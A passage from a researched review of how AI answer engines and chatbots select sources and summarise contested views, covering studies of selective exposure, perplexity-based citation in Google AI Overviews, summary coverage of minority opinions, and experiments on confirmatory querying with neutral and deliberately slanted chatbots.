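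Turning statements into questions also leaves slanted questions as they are. "Why should we ban bottled water?" is already a question, so models following the instructions from Dubois and colleagues would have repeated it unchanged. Bing went further when it rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons", which removes the user's opinion and also asks for the other side. Neither team compared the two kinds of rewriting.

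## How readers choose links and how answer engines choose sources

A conventional search engine ranks documents and lets the reader choose which to open, while an answer engine also chooses which ones to write from. In their summary conjecture, Sharma, Liao and Xiao assume that readers mostly open documents that seem likely to agree with them. People do prefer such documents, but only slightly in everyday searches, and answer engines have their own biases in selecting sources.

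### The preference for agreement in experiments

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined studies of selective exposure covering 300 groups of participants. In a typical study, people stated an attitude or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, half of which agreed with them. On average, they preferred the ones that agreed, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.36, which Hart and colleagues convert to odds of 1.92 to 1. At those odds, a reader choosing between two articles, one from each side, would open the agreeable one about 66 per cent of the time.

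The preference varied a lot with the situation. It was stronger for political issues (0.46) than for business decisions (0.20), and it disappeared when the articles seemed low in quality. It reversed, to −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for the task, such as when participants were preparing for a debate. The reversal is based on only 11 groups, but it suggests that people will look for opposing information when they have a use for it.

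Most of these studies differ from a web search. Their median publication year is 1981, 84 per cent of the groups were university students, and the studies most commonly offered two articles on each side. Search results rarely divide so evenly, and their titles may not reveal which side they take. People also often click a result because of its place on the page, whether or not it is relevant, according to evidence reviewed in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025).

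### What Google shows and what people follow

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) examines Google's choices separately from its users' choices. American volunteers installed a browser extension around the 2018 and 2020 elections that saved the search results that appeared on their screens, about 105,000 pages in 2018 and 228,000 in 2020. The researchers also collected records of which results people followed and which other sites they visited.

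Each news site's score runs from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table shows the difference in score between the average strong Republican's news and the average strong Democrat's.

| | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News in the results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

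People's choice of links widened the partisan gap by 0.044 in 2018 and 0.059 in 2020, on a scale two units wide. Most of this widening seems to come from strong Republicans. After allowing for the wording of queries, Robertson and colleagues found that strong Republicans followed links to sources further to the right than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. The small partisan gap in what Google showed people was largely due to differences in their queries and backgrounds.

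These averages could hide some selection, because the scores describe whole websites. Someone who visits a newspaper's site for the football results has no reason to avoid one whose politics they don't share. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, dealt with this by separating political articles from other news in the browsing histories of more than 7,000 people in five European countries and the United States. Liberals and conservatives differed more in the sites they visited for political news than in those they visited for other news, and the difference grew when the researchers counted only visits of at least two minutes. In the United States, the separation score for political news approached 0.3, a level that researchers often treat as a sign of enclaves. The 2019 data include all routes to the news, so they don't show how much of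 this separation began with a search.

Search may even make people's news use more varied. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) reviews experiments in which people spent more time on search results that matched their attitudes, but it also links search engines to more varied news use, as does the Reuters Institute's review. The figures from Robertson and colleagues are consistent with this, since the largest partisan gap was in all the news people visited. An answer engine can remove people's choice of links on a results page, but people can still go straight to their favourite news sites.

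### Searches that end without a click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent when it showed none. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

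The summaries may not have caused all of this difference. Google produces them more often for long queries and questions, which people may be able to settle without opening a page. They appeared for 53 per cent of searches with ten or more words and 8 per cent of those with one or two. Pew Research Center also repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen something different in March.

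Even if the summaries caused the whole difference, they would have prevented a click in only about 6 visits out of 100. Most searches ended without a click on a result whether or not a summary appeared, so document-selection bias has little opportunity to operate. In the experiment reported in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), only about two-thirds of participants viewed any search results. One explained that the results page showed what most of the websites were saying. Participants who viewed results answered correctly in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the others, although more careful people may have been more likely to look.

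For many searches, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is a quick look at a page of short extracts that a search engine has already selected and ranked, rather than a choice between articles.

### What perplexity measures

Developers of answer engines don't publish exactly how their systems choose sources, so researchers have to work it out from the citations. One possible influence is how predictable a page's text is to a language model. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*. For a text of *N* tokens,

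perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*w*<sub>i</sub>))

where *P*(*w*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. The part inside the outer brackets is the average penalty from next-token training, and the exponential turns it back from a logarithm into an ordinary number.

If a passage has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, each penalty is −log 0.25, or about 1.386. The average is therefore also 1.386, and the perplexity is e<sup>1.386</sup>, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the average penalty is about 0.693 and the perplexity is 2.

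Plain wording and stock phrases lower perplexity, while unusual names or an eccentric style raise it. A false or one-sided claim can have very low perplexity if its wording is familiar.

### The pages that AI Overviews cite

In *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025) sent 5,000 questions to Google in June 2025. Of these, 4,060 produced both an AI Overview and ordinary results. For those questions, they collected the pages cited in the overview and the pages listed on the first page of results, 98,477 in total. They took a passage of about 128 characters from each page and measured its perplexity with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

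AI Overviews cited 47 per cent of these pages. Among pages for the same question, lowering a passage's perplexity by one standard deviation (9.5, compared with an average perplexity of 16.4) raised its page's estimated chance of being cited to 56 per cent. Perplexity had no clear relation to a page's rank in Google's ordinary results. Cited passages were also more alike than uncited ones. Pairs of cited passages scored 0.037 higher on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, where the average for all pairs was 0.54. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which suggests a modest loss of diversity among one answer's sources by this measure.

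Both results depend on how Ma and colleagues picked the passages. From each page that an overview cited, they took the passage most similar to the overview's text. From other pages, they took the extract that Google displayed. A language model wrote the overview, so passages that resemble it are likely to be predictable to a similar model. They are also likely to resemble one another, because the researchers matched them all to the same overview. Some of the difference could therefore have appeared even if AI Overviews had cited pages at random.

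A second analysis treated cited and uncited pages more equally. For every overview sentence with a citation, the researchers took the best-matching passage from each page, whether or not the sentence cited it. Only 4 per cent of these pairings were citations, but a reduction of one standard deviation in perplexity raised the chance to nearly 6 per cent. This is better evidence that predictability matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the system presumably wrote each sentence from the pages it cited, and their passages would naturally be closer to its wording. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the similarity analysis this way.

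### Gemini without the search engine

To test whether Google had designed AI Overviews to favour predictable pages, Ma and colleagues gave the same passages in random order to Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, and asked it to answer each question with citations. Gemini cited about a third of the passages. Reducing a passage's perplexity by one standard deviation raised its chance of being cited by about 6 percentage points. Pairs of cited passages were 0.12 more similar than uncited pairs, a much larger difference than in AI Overviews. Gemini also favoured passages near the start of the document.

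The same pattern can therefore arise without the rest of Google's search system. The researchers also found it in Bing's answers from 2023 and in a test with one of OpenAI's models. But the Gemini test is not independent of the first analysis, because it reused passages that the researchers had picked in two ways. Gemini may have cited the passages matched to AI Overviews because they probably answer the question more directly than extracts from Google's results.

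Ma and colleagues then tested what would happen if website owners used a language model to improve their pages. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite every passage to be clearer and more engaging, then repeated the test. Their results imply that the average answer went from about 8 citations to 9. When they also told Gemini to try to get the page into AI Overviews, the average rose to about 10. Similarity among the cited passages fell by 0.03 with the first prompt and 0.07 with the second.

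Similarity across all the passages fell slightly, by about 0.01, although one might expect pages rewritten by a single model to become more alike. Ma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting made more pages predictable enough for Gemini to use, so its answers could draw on a wider range of them.

The change also affected people's own writing. In another experiment, 147 people used a custom answer engine to research whether schools should ban smartphones, then wrote a recommendation. Those whose engine used rewritten pages finished about 1.6 minutes sooner and wrote more varied text, scoring 0.36 higher on a measure that is roughly the number of distinct sentences. This measure doesn't show whether they considered more arguments for and against a ban.

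### Whether next-token prediction is the cause

Ma and colleagues attribute the preference for predictable pages to next-token prediction. They argue that a model writes by choosing probable tokens, and that predictable sources help it produce predictable text. But the next-token loss does not reward a model for citing predictable pages, and a model can restate a fact from a strangely worded page in ordinary prose.

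The rewriting experiment partly tests the argument. If more predictable sources make a model's answers more predictable, the answers' perplexity should have fallen when Gemini received rewritten passages. It fell by only about 0.04 from an average of around 8.4, too little to distinguish from chance. This result doesn't support the proposed mechanism, although the answers may already have been about as predictable as they could be.

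Later training could also explain the preference. Gemini has been through instruction and preference training, and the people who rate answers may prefer those based on clear sources. Ma and colleagues did not test a base model. Their rewriting experiment can't separate predictability from clarity, because it changed both, and it changed every passage at once. A better test would put the same claim twice in one document, once in common wording and once in unusual wording, and check which passage the model cites. Running this test on a base model and its assistant version would show whether the preference comes from next-token training.

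The preference may also start before a language model reads any pages. An answer engine first uses a *retriever*, a program that finds pages relevant to the query. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Sunhao Dai and colleagues whose title states that neural retrievers "are biased towards LLM-generated content". Text written by language models tends to have low perplexity, so a retriever with this bias would favor predictable pages. Ma and colleagues' explanation would not apply to the retriever, because it doesn't write the answer.

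Answer engines sometimes cite pages written by AI. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An AI-text detector classified about 16 per cent of the cited pages they could retrieve as AI-generated, with rates from 7 per cent for ChatGPT to 28 per cent for Copilot. They did not run the same check on ordinary search results, so it is unclear whether the engines favour AI-generated pages or cite them about as often as they appear on the web.

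### How sources differ between systems

Huang and colleagues compared the sources used by different systems, using 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They sent the queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Google, and collected both Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results. Google produced an AI Overview for 57.8 per cent of the queries.

| | Google's ordinary results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
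|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per query | 9 to 10 | 7.0 on average | median of 3 |
| Share from social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Share from encyclopaedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Share from news outlets | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Huang and colleagues also compared the 100 websites that each system cited most. They measured overlap by dividing the number of sites on both lists by the total number of different sites across the two. The score was 68 per cent for AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results, and 24 to 25 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and each of the Google lists. These scores are lower than the share of sites the lists have in common. Two lists of 100 sites score 25 per cent if they share 40 sites, and 68 per cent if they share about 81.

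The near absence of social media could matter for information diversity, because forums contain personal experience and opinions that encyclopaedias leave out. But not all answer engines cite social media so rarely. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the researchers used it through OpenAI's API. Allaham and Diakopoulos used the ordinary ChatGPT website and found an average of 14.7 sources per answer. YouTube and Reddit were among the 25 sites cited most often overall by the four engines they studied.

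The type of question probably matters too. The queries in *Answer Bubbles* come from a collection made around 2018 and mostly seek facts, for which an encyclopaedia is often the best source. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping questions. Social media made up 34 per cent of Google's sources, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's and 1 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. For a separate 1,000 requests for product rankings, the average overlap between the sites an AI system cited and Google's top ten ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-4o to 15 per cent for Perplexity. Chen and colleagues calculated the overlap for each query separately, so these figures aren't comparable with those for the lists of 100 sites.

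Both studies suggest that answer engines use fewer social sources than Google's ordinary results. Neither examined political disputes or checked which side the sources took.

### Hedging and the use of cited pages

Huang and colleagues also counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5 per cent of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5 per cent with search, and 1.0 per cent in AI Overviews. Words such as "always" and "never" also fell, from 1.0 per cent to 0.7 and 0.5 per cent, although the researchers describe confident language as preserved. The answers became more assertive only in the sense that hedging fell proportionally more.

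Less hedging isn't necessarily a fault, since hedging about the date of a battle is less warranted when a model has just looked it up than when it relies on its training. AI Overviews also uses a different company's model, so only the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o-mini isolates the effect of search. To show that answer engines remove justified doubt, researchers would have to compare the hedging in each answer with the hedging in its sources.

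Huang and colleagues examined how much of each answer its cited pages supported, using a smaller set of 1,100 queries per system. They split the answers into single factual statements and used a classifier to estimate how likely each cited page was to support each statement. They then compared each page's average score with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer. If three pages score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, so the first is over-represented by 0.2 and the third is under-represented by the same amount. The average distance from the mean in this example is 0.13. It was 0.164 in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 0.177 in AI Overviews, so both systems drew on their sources unevenly.

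GPT-4o-mini's answers over-represented Wikipedia by 2.6 points, and AI Overviews did so by 5.4. They under-represented pages of fewer than 200 words by 13.4 and 17.7 points respectively, and government sites by about 4 points each. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone were 13.8 points below average, and social media and forums 22.1 points. A list of citations that includes Reddit may therefore make an answer seem to draw on a wider range of sources than it does.

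The scores measure how well a source supports the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it. A Wikipedia article on a battle would support most factual statements about the battle even if the model had taken them from elsewhere, while a forum thread might support only a few. The researchers also did not check the classifier's judgements by hand for this study. The results are good evidence that forum pages had little in common with the final answers, but weaker evidence that the models ignored those pages.

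### Predictable sources and agreeable sources

Preferring predictable pages is different from preferring pages that agree with the user. Perplexity, as Ma and colleagues measured it, depends only on a passage and the model used to score it, so it is the same for supporters and opponents of student debt forgiveness. If both type the same query, a preference for predictable text will not by itself lead an engine to give them different sources. Predictable sources could still favour one side, as typical answers can, but they would favour the same side for everyone who typed that query.

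Readers' own choices, by contrast, depend on what each reader believes. An answer engine could therefore weaken the connection between people's opinions and their sources while giving each person a narrower set of sources. This offers some support for the summary conjecture, but document-selection bias is small in everyday searches, which limits the possible gain.

An answer engine that favours predictable text could still favour sources that agree with the user, because the wording of the query affects how predictable a passage is. Ma and colleagues measured each passage on its own, whereas an answer engine processes it together with the query. The perplexity of a passage about people who have already repaid their loans might fall from 4 to 2 after the query "why student debt forgiveness is unfair". An engine that favours the text that is most predictable in context would then be more likely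 to cite the passage for an opponent of forgiveness than for a supporter who worded the query differently. Researchers could test this by measuring the perplexity of the same passages after opposite queries and checking whether the citations change with it.

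## What a summary keeps and what it leaves out

Sharma, Liao and Xiao conjecture that a summary could show people views they would have skipped. This depends on which documents the model receives and how much of them it includes. Suppose there are ten documents about student debt forgiveness, five for and five against, and the person searching is in favour.

| What she reads | For | Against | Share that agrees with her |
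|---|---|---|---|
| Four documents she picks herself | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| A summary of five documents found by a slanted query | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A summary of all ten that drops three opposing documents | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| A summary of all ten that covers each equally | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The summary of the slanted search is more one-sided than her own choices, even if it represents its five documents perfectly. The third summary starts from a balanced set but loses most of the benefit by leaving things out. The share that agrees with her falls to half only when the set is balanced and the summary preserves that balance. Her own choices in this example are more one-sided than usual. At the average preference that Hart and colleagues found, about 66 per cent of the documents she opened would agree with her, and the third summary would be more one-sided than her own choices.

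### True statements from a one-sided set

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a lopsided set of documents tilts an answer. The researchers used 210 contested questions on 42 topics and added documents arguing for one side to the collection that the system searched. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received five documents and wrote a three-to-five-sentence answer using only those documents. Another model classed each answer as for (+1), against (−1) or neutral (0), and the researchers averaged the scores.

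The tilt grew as the share of added documents rose. When they made up 6.4 per cent of the debate documents on a topic, the average score was +0.115 if they argued in favour and −0.129 if against. At 18.9 per cent, the scores were +0.373 and −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 percentage points. The added documents also made up a larger share of what the model read than of the collection, filling an average of 1.7 of the five places in one direction and 1.4 in the other.

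The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the model that its material might be one-sided and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. In the other, a small classifier labelled the documents the search had found by stance, and the software gave the model two in favour, two against and one neutral.

| | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|
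| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction alone removed about a third of the tilt in one direction and a tenth in the other. This is unsurprising, since a model that may write only from its documents can't add arguments they lack. Leung and Urminsky changed people's conclusions with an instruction alone, but their chatbot wasn't confined to five documents. The two remedies together removed about 94 per cent of the tilt in both directions. They also worked on four models from other companies, whose scores ranged from −0.424 to +0.495 without the remedies and stayed within 0.063 of zero with them.

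Choosing varied documents worked less well than choosing balanced ones. A standard method that picks documents unlike those already picked produced scores of +0.197 and −0.148. When the added documents argued against, this method included slightly fewer of them than the balancing method did, yet the answers tilted further. Five documents can use different words and arguments and still take the same side. So Ma and colleagues' similarity scores for the pages cited in AI Overviews can't show whether both sides were present.

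An average near zero doesn't prove that each answer was balanced, because one-sided answers in opposite directions cancel out. A test without the added documents provides better evidence. GPT-5.4 rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and the two remedies raised the rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 while hardly changing the ratings for accuracy. Equal numbers of documents for and against suit questions on which both sides have a real case, but two for and two against would misrepresent the evidence on whether vaccines cause autism.

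These experiments did not involve people with opinions, so the summaries tilted the same way for every reader. If someone typed a slanted query, the tilt would tend to match that person's opinion.

### How many of the differing answers a summary includes

A model's summary can also leave out views that its source documents contain. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this called DiverseSumm. It has 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles, and questions that the articles answer differently. An average story has about eight or nine such answers, and people checked how many of them appeared in each model's summary.

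About 96 per cent of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles, but the summaries included only 37 per cent of the differing answers, or about three per story. GPT-4's prompt could not hold all ten articles at the time, so it was given five sentences from each, which must have excluded some answers. But a version of GPT-3.5 that was given the full articles did no better, at 36 per cent. The models tended to cover the first and last articles and leave out those in the middle.

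Later models did better, although their results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones because the scoring differs. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge what share of the DiverseSumm questions a reader could answer correctly from each summary. The share was 55 per cent for GPT-4o's summaries, 48 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet's and 33 per cent for GPT-3.5's.

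Padmakumar and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at choosing what to include, so they took that choice away from them. The model first broke each article into short key points. A statistical method called a *determinantal point process* then selected a varied subset, and the model rewrote the selected points as a summary. The method gives each possible subset a weight equal to the determinant of its table of similarities. For two points with similarity *s*, the weight is

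1 × 1 − *s* × *s* = 1 − *s*²

Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 get a weight of 0.19, while two unrelated points with a similarity of 0.1 get 0.99, so the method is about five times as likely to select the unrelated pair. Coverage rose to 58 per cent for GPT-4o, 59 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 47 per cent for GPT-3.5. So when the method selected the material, the models could express some of what their earlier summaries had left out. Even Claude 3 Sonnet's summaries still left about two-fifths of the questions unanswered.

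Two articles in DiverseSumm may answer a question differently just because they report different details, so a summary that omits one of the answers has not necessarily omitted an opinion. A short summary also has to leave something out. The test is a good measure of how much of the range of information a summary keeps, but a weaker measure of whether it keeps both sides of a dispute.

Newer models still leave out more than people do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on DiverseSumm and four other collections. Raters who did not know who had written each summary scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The ratings cover informativeness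 in general, so they don't show whether the newer models include more of the differing answers than GPT-4o did.

Models do better when the request names the view to look for. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) tested models on summarising one political perspective from a set of documents with mixed views. The summaries had strong coverage and faithfulness, and were best when the system generated several and kept the highest-ranked one. An answer engine could summarise each side separately and then combine the results, provided its search had found documents from both.

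### Opinions that few people hold

When a summary covers five documents on each side of a question, giving the sides equal space also gives them space in proportion to their numbers. When nine documents are on one side and one is on the other, a summary can't do both. Proportional space would leave the dissenting document a tenth of the text, and a short summary might omit it entirely. For information diversity within one answer, including the dissenting view matters more than how much space it gets.

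*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on public opinions collected in the United States. For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI has changed people's lives, 1,000 people each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most Americans'. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

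People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on the open question about AI. Random groups of people differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also used software to find people whose opinions were unusual in content, and they scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Fewer than a tenth of the people in either group were in both, because many who thought they were in the minority had written something quite common.

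These gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings matched people's own imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.48. The gaps may also understate the loss of rare arguments, because a summary can score fairly well for someone by stating their general position without their reason for it. For example, one participant supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and a general sentence about support for tariffs would leave that reason out.

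Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, made summaries of opinions fairer with prompts that framed the task in terms of how many people held each view. This worked especially well in larger models. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), smaller models may not extract those counts reliably. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) instead selects a small but representative set of opinions before the model sees any, because models tend to give majority views too much weight when nobody controls the mix they receive.

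### Which comments reach Reddit's answers

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* is the largest study of a working system. It examines Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and writes a single answer from users' posts and comments. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) turned real posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 short queries and submitted each one three times. They also collected the full discussions behind the answers, a total of 14.68 million comments, to compare the comments the system used with those it did not.

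The system strongly favoured comments that Reddit users had already voted up. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91 per cent of the comments in its discussion, compared with 45 per cent for the typical comment that was not selected. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1 per cent of the total but only 0.53 per cent of those selected. Selected comments were about one-sixth as likely to carry Reddit's label for comments that divide voters.

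Within the same discussion, formal comments were also more likely to be selected, and comments about personal experience were less likely. These differences were smaller but remained after the researchers allowed for votes and position. The final answers had even less personal voice than the comments they quoted. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the quoted comments and 0.06 per cent of the answers. A reader may therefore be unable to tell whether a piece of advice reflects one person's experience or broad agreement. *Answer Bubbles* also found that forum pages contributed little to the answers that cited them.

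Some of this selection is probably useful, since users vote down comments that are rude or wrong as well as those they disagree with. Goyal and colleagues did not classify the opinions in the comments, so we can't tell from the results how many reasonable minority views disappeared. Reddit ranks comments by votes, so a person reading the discussion would also tend to see highly rated ones first, but could scroll down to the rest. The answers did draw on a broad range of communities, typically about seven, and fewer than a fifth of the posts came from the one where the question began.

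When queries from the larger communities were repeated, about 90 per cent of answer pairs were nearly identical if both runs found the same posts. If the posts differed, only one pair in 8,657 was nearly identical. Changing what the search finds is therefore likely to widen the range of views more than changing how the model writes, which agrees with the results for balanced documents.

The selection in this study favours popular comments regardless of who is asking, so it is closer to a preference for typical answers than to a tendency to agree with the user.

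### Group statements that took in criticism

The best evidence that a model can give minority views due weight comes from the Habermas Machine, a system built for such tasks. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, and the system wrote a statement for the whole group. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

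The Habermas Machine chooses its statements by a simulated election. One language model writes many candidate statements, a second predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick the winners. The members then vote on which winning statement goes forward.

To find out how much weight the minority received, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. They then estimated the weight *w* in

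statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and *w* was also 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticism it rose to 0.36. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. Members preferred the revised statement in about two-thirds of cases, so the statements kept their general support as the minority gained weight.

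Group members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, although the mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals. Outside raters saw no clear difference in how well the statements included the minority's view, but thought the system's statements reflected the majority's view better.

These results don't carry over directly to answer engines. The weight *w* measures a statement's position, not how many of the minority's arguments it contains, and a statement of common ground has a different purpose from a survey of views. The Habermas Machine's training also mattered. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that the system, which used the older model Chinchilla, did better than the larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt alone. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later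 essay, attributes most of the members' support for the system's statements to its simulated election, which ordinary chatbots lack. The voting rule could also be changed to give minorities more weight.

The minority's weight rose above its share of the group only after members had read the first statement and objected to it. But when an answer engine summarises ten articles on student debt, the people who wrote them never see the summary, so they can't point out an argument it has dropped.

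## What people ask and believe after searching with a chatbot

A person who suspects that a summary has left out an argument can ask the chatbot for it. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, people seldom asked for opposing arguments, and those using a chatbot asked for arguments supporting their own view more often than those using a search engine did.

### The same documents through a search engine and a chatbot

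The first experiment had 115 participants in the United States. Each person rated their attitude toward one of three issues: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement) or canceling student debt. The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They then researched the issue with at least three queries and wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words.

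Forty people used a search engine that listed articles with a title and a short preview. Another 38 used a GPT-4 chatbot that wrote answers from passages it retrieved, and 37 used a version that also linked to its sources. For each issue, all three systems searched the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. The researchers instructed both chatbots to stay neutral.

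The main measure was *confirmatory querying*, the share of a person's queries that favour their prior view minus the share that oppose it. Someone with two queries for their own side, one against and one neutral scores 25 per cent. The researchers scored the sentences of the essays in the same way. Finally, everyone rated two new articles on five-point scales, one consonant with their prior view and one dissonant. Each gap in the table is the consonant article's rating minus the dissonant article's.

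| | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with links | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 0.01 |
| Attitude change towards prior view | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| One-sidedness of essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 0.998 |
| Gap in agreement | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
| Gap in trust | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gap in perceived extremeness | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | 0.21 |

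Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a score of 15 per cent means the average person made about half a query more for their own side than against it. Most queries took neither side. The groups were also small and, judging from the published figures, the true difference between the search engine and the chatbot without links could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percentage points.

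Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more of their opinions when they write in full sentences. One participant told the chatbot that American college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking about debt forgiveness. People may also share their views with a chatbot because they treat it as a conversation partner.

Since both chatbots had instructions to be neutral, these results concern what people ask, not whether models favour consonant answers.

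The evidence on whether the chatbots also affected people's opinions is mixed. The gap in agreement between the two articles more than doubled, but stated attitudes and essays were no more one-sided than with the search engine. If chatbot users had absorbed much more one-sided information, some of it should have appeared in their essays. Sharma and colleagues write that biased querying led to the larger gaps, but they report no test of that link. Of the six outcomes they compared, only the gap in agreement would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

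Short sessions may be too weak to change attitudes on issues like these. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people slanted or neutral search results and AI-generated podcasts. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion or gun control.

The first experiment also provides a rough check on the summary conjecture. People using the search engine opened an average of 4.48 consonant articles and 3.28 dissonant ones, so 58 per cent of the articles they opened favoured their own side. Chatbot users spent an average of 117 seconds reading consonant answers and 79 seconds reading dissonant ones, so consonant answers took up 60 per cent of that time. Clicks and seconds aren't directly comparable, and people probably spent longer on consonant answers partly because they had requested more of them.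 But these figures don't suggest that replacing a list of articles with written answers made people's reading more balanced. Links to sources made little difference, since people clicked fewer than one every two sessions.

The two systems differed in retrieval method as well as format. The chatbots retrieved passages by meaning, while the search engine used Double Metaphone, an algorithm that matches words by how they sound. That algorithm suits a few keywords better than a long question, so people may have learned to give the search engine short queries with less room for opinion. With such different methods, it seems unlikely that the same query would retrieve the same articles in both systems, although Sharma and colleagues say it would. An experiment that used one retrieval method for both would give a clearer answer.

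### Searching with a slanted chatbot

In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately slanted the chatbot by removing documents that supported one side from its collection and prompting it to favour the other. Of 148 new participants, 73 used a chatbot slanted towards their own view and 75 used one slanted against it. The 75 chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group, bringing the total to 223.

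| | Consonant chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Dissonant chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% | below 0.001 |
| Attitude change towards prior view | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| One-sidedness of essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% | below 0.001 |
| Gap in agreement | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 | below 0.001 |
| Gap in trust | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.057 |
| Gap in perceived extremeness | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 | 0.04 |

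A chatbot that agreed with people led them to ask for much more agreement. When the chatbot disagreed, their queries hardly changed, but their essays became more balanced. The 43 per cent figure describes how people respond to a chatbot that agrees with them, not how often chatbots agree.

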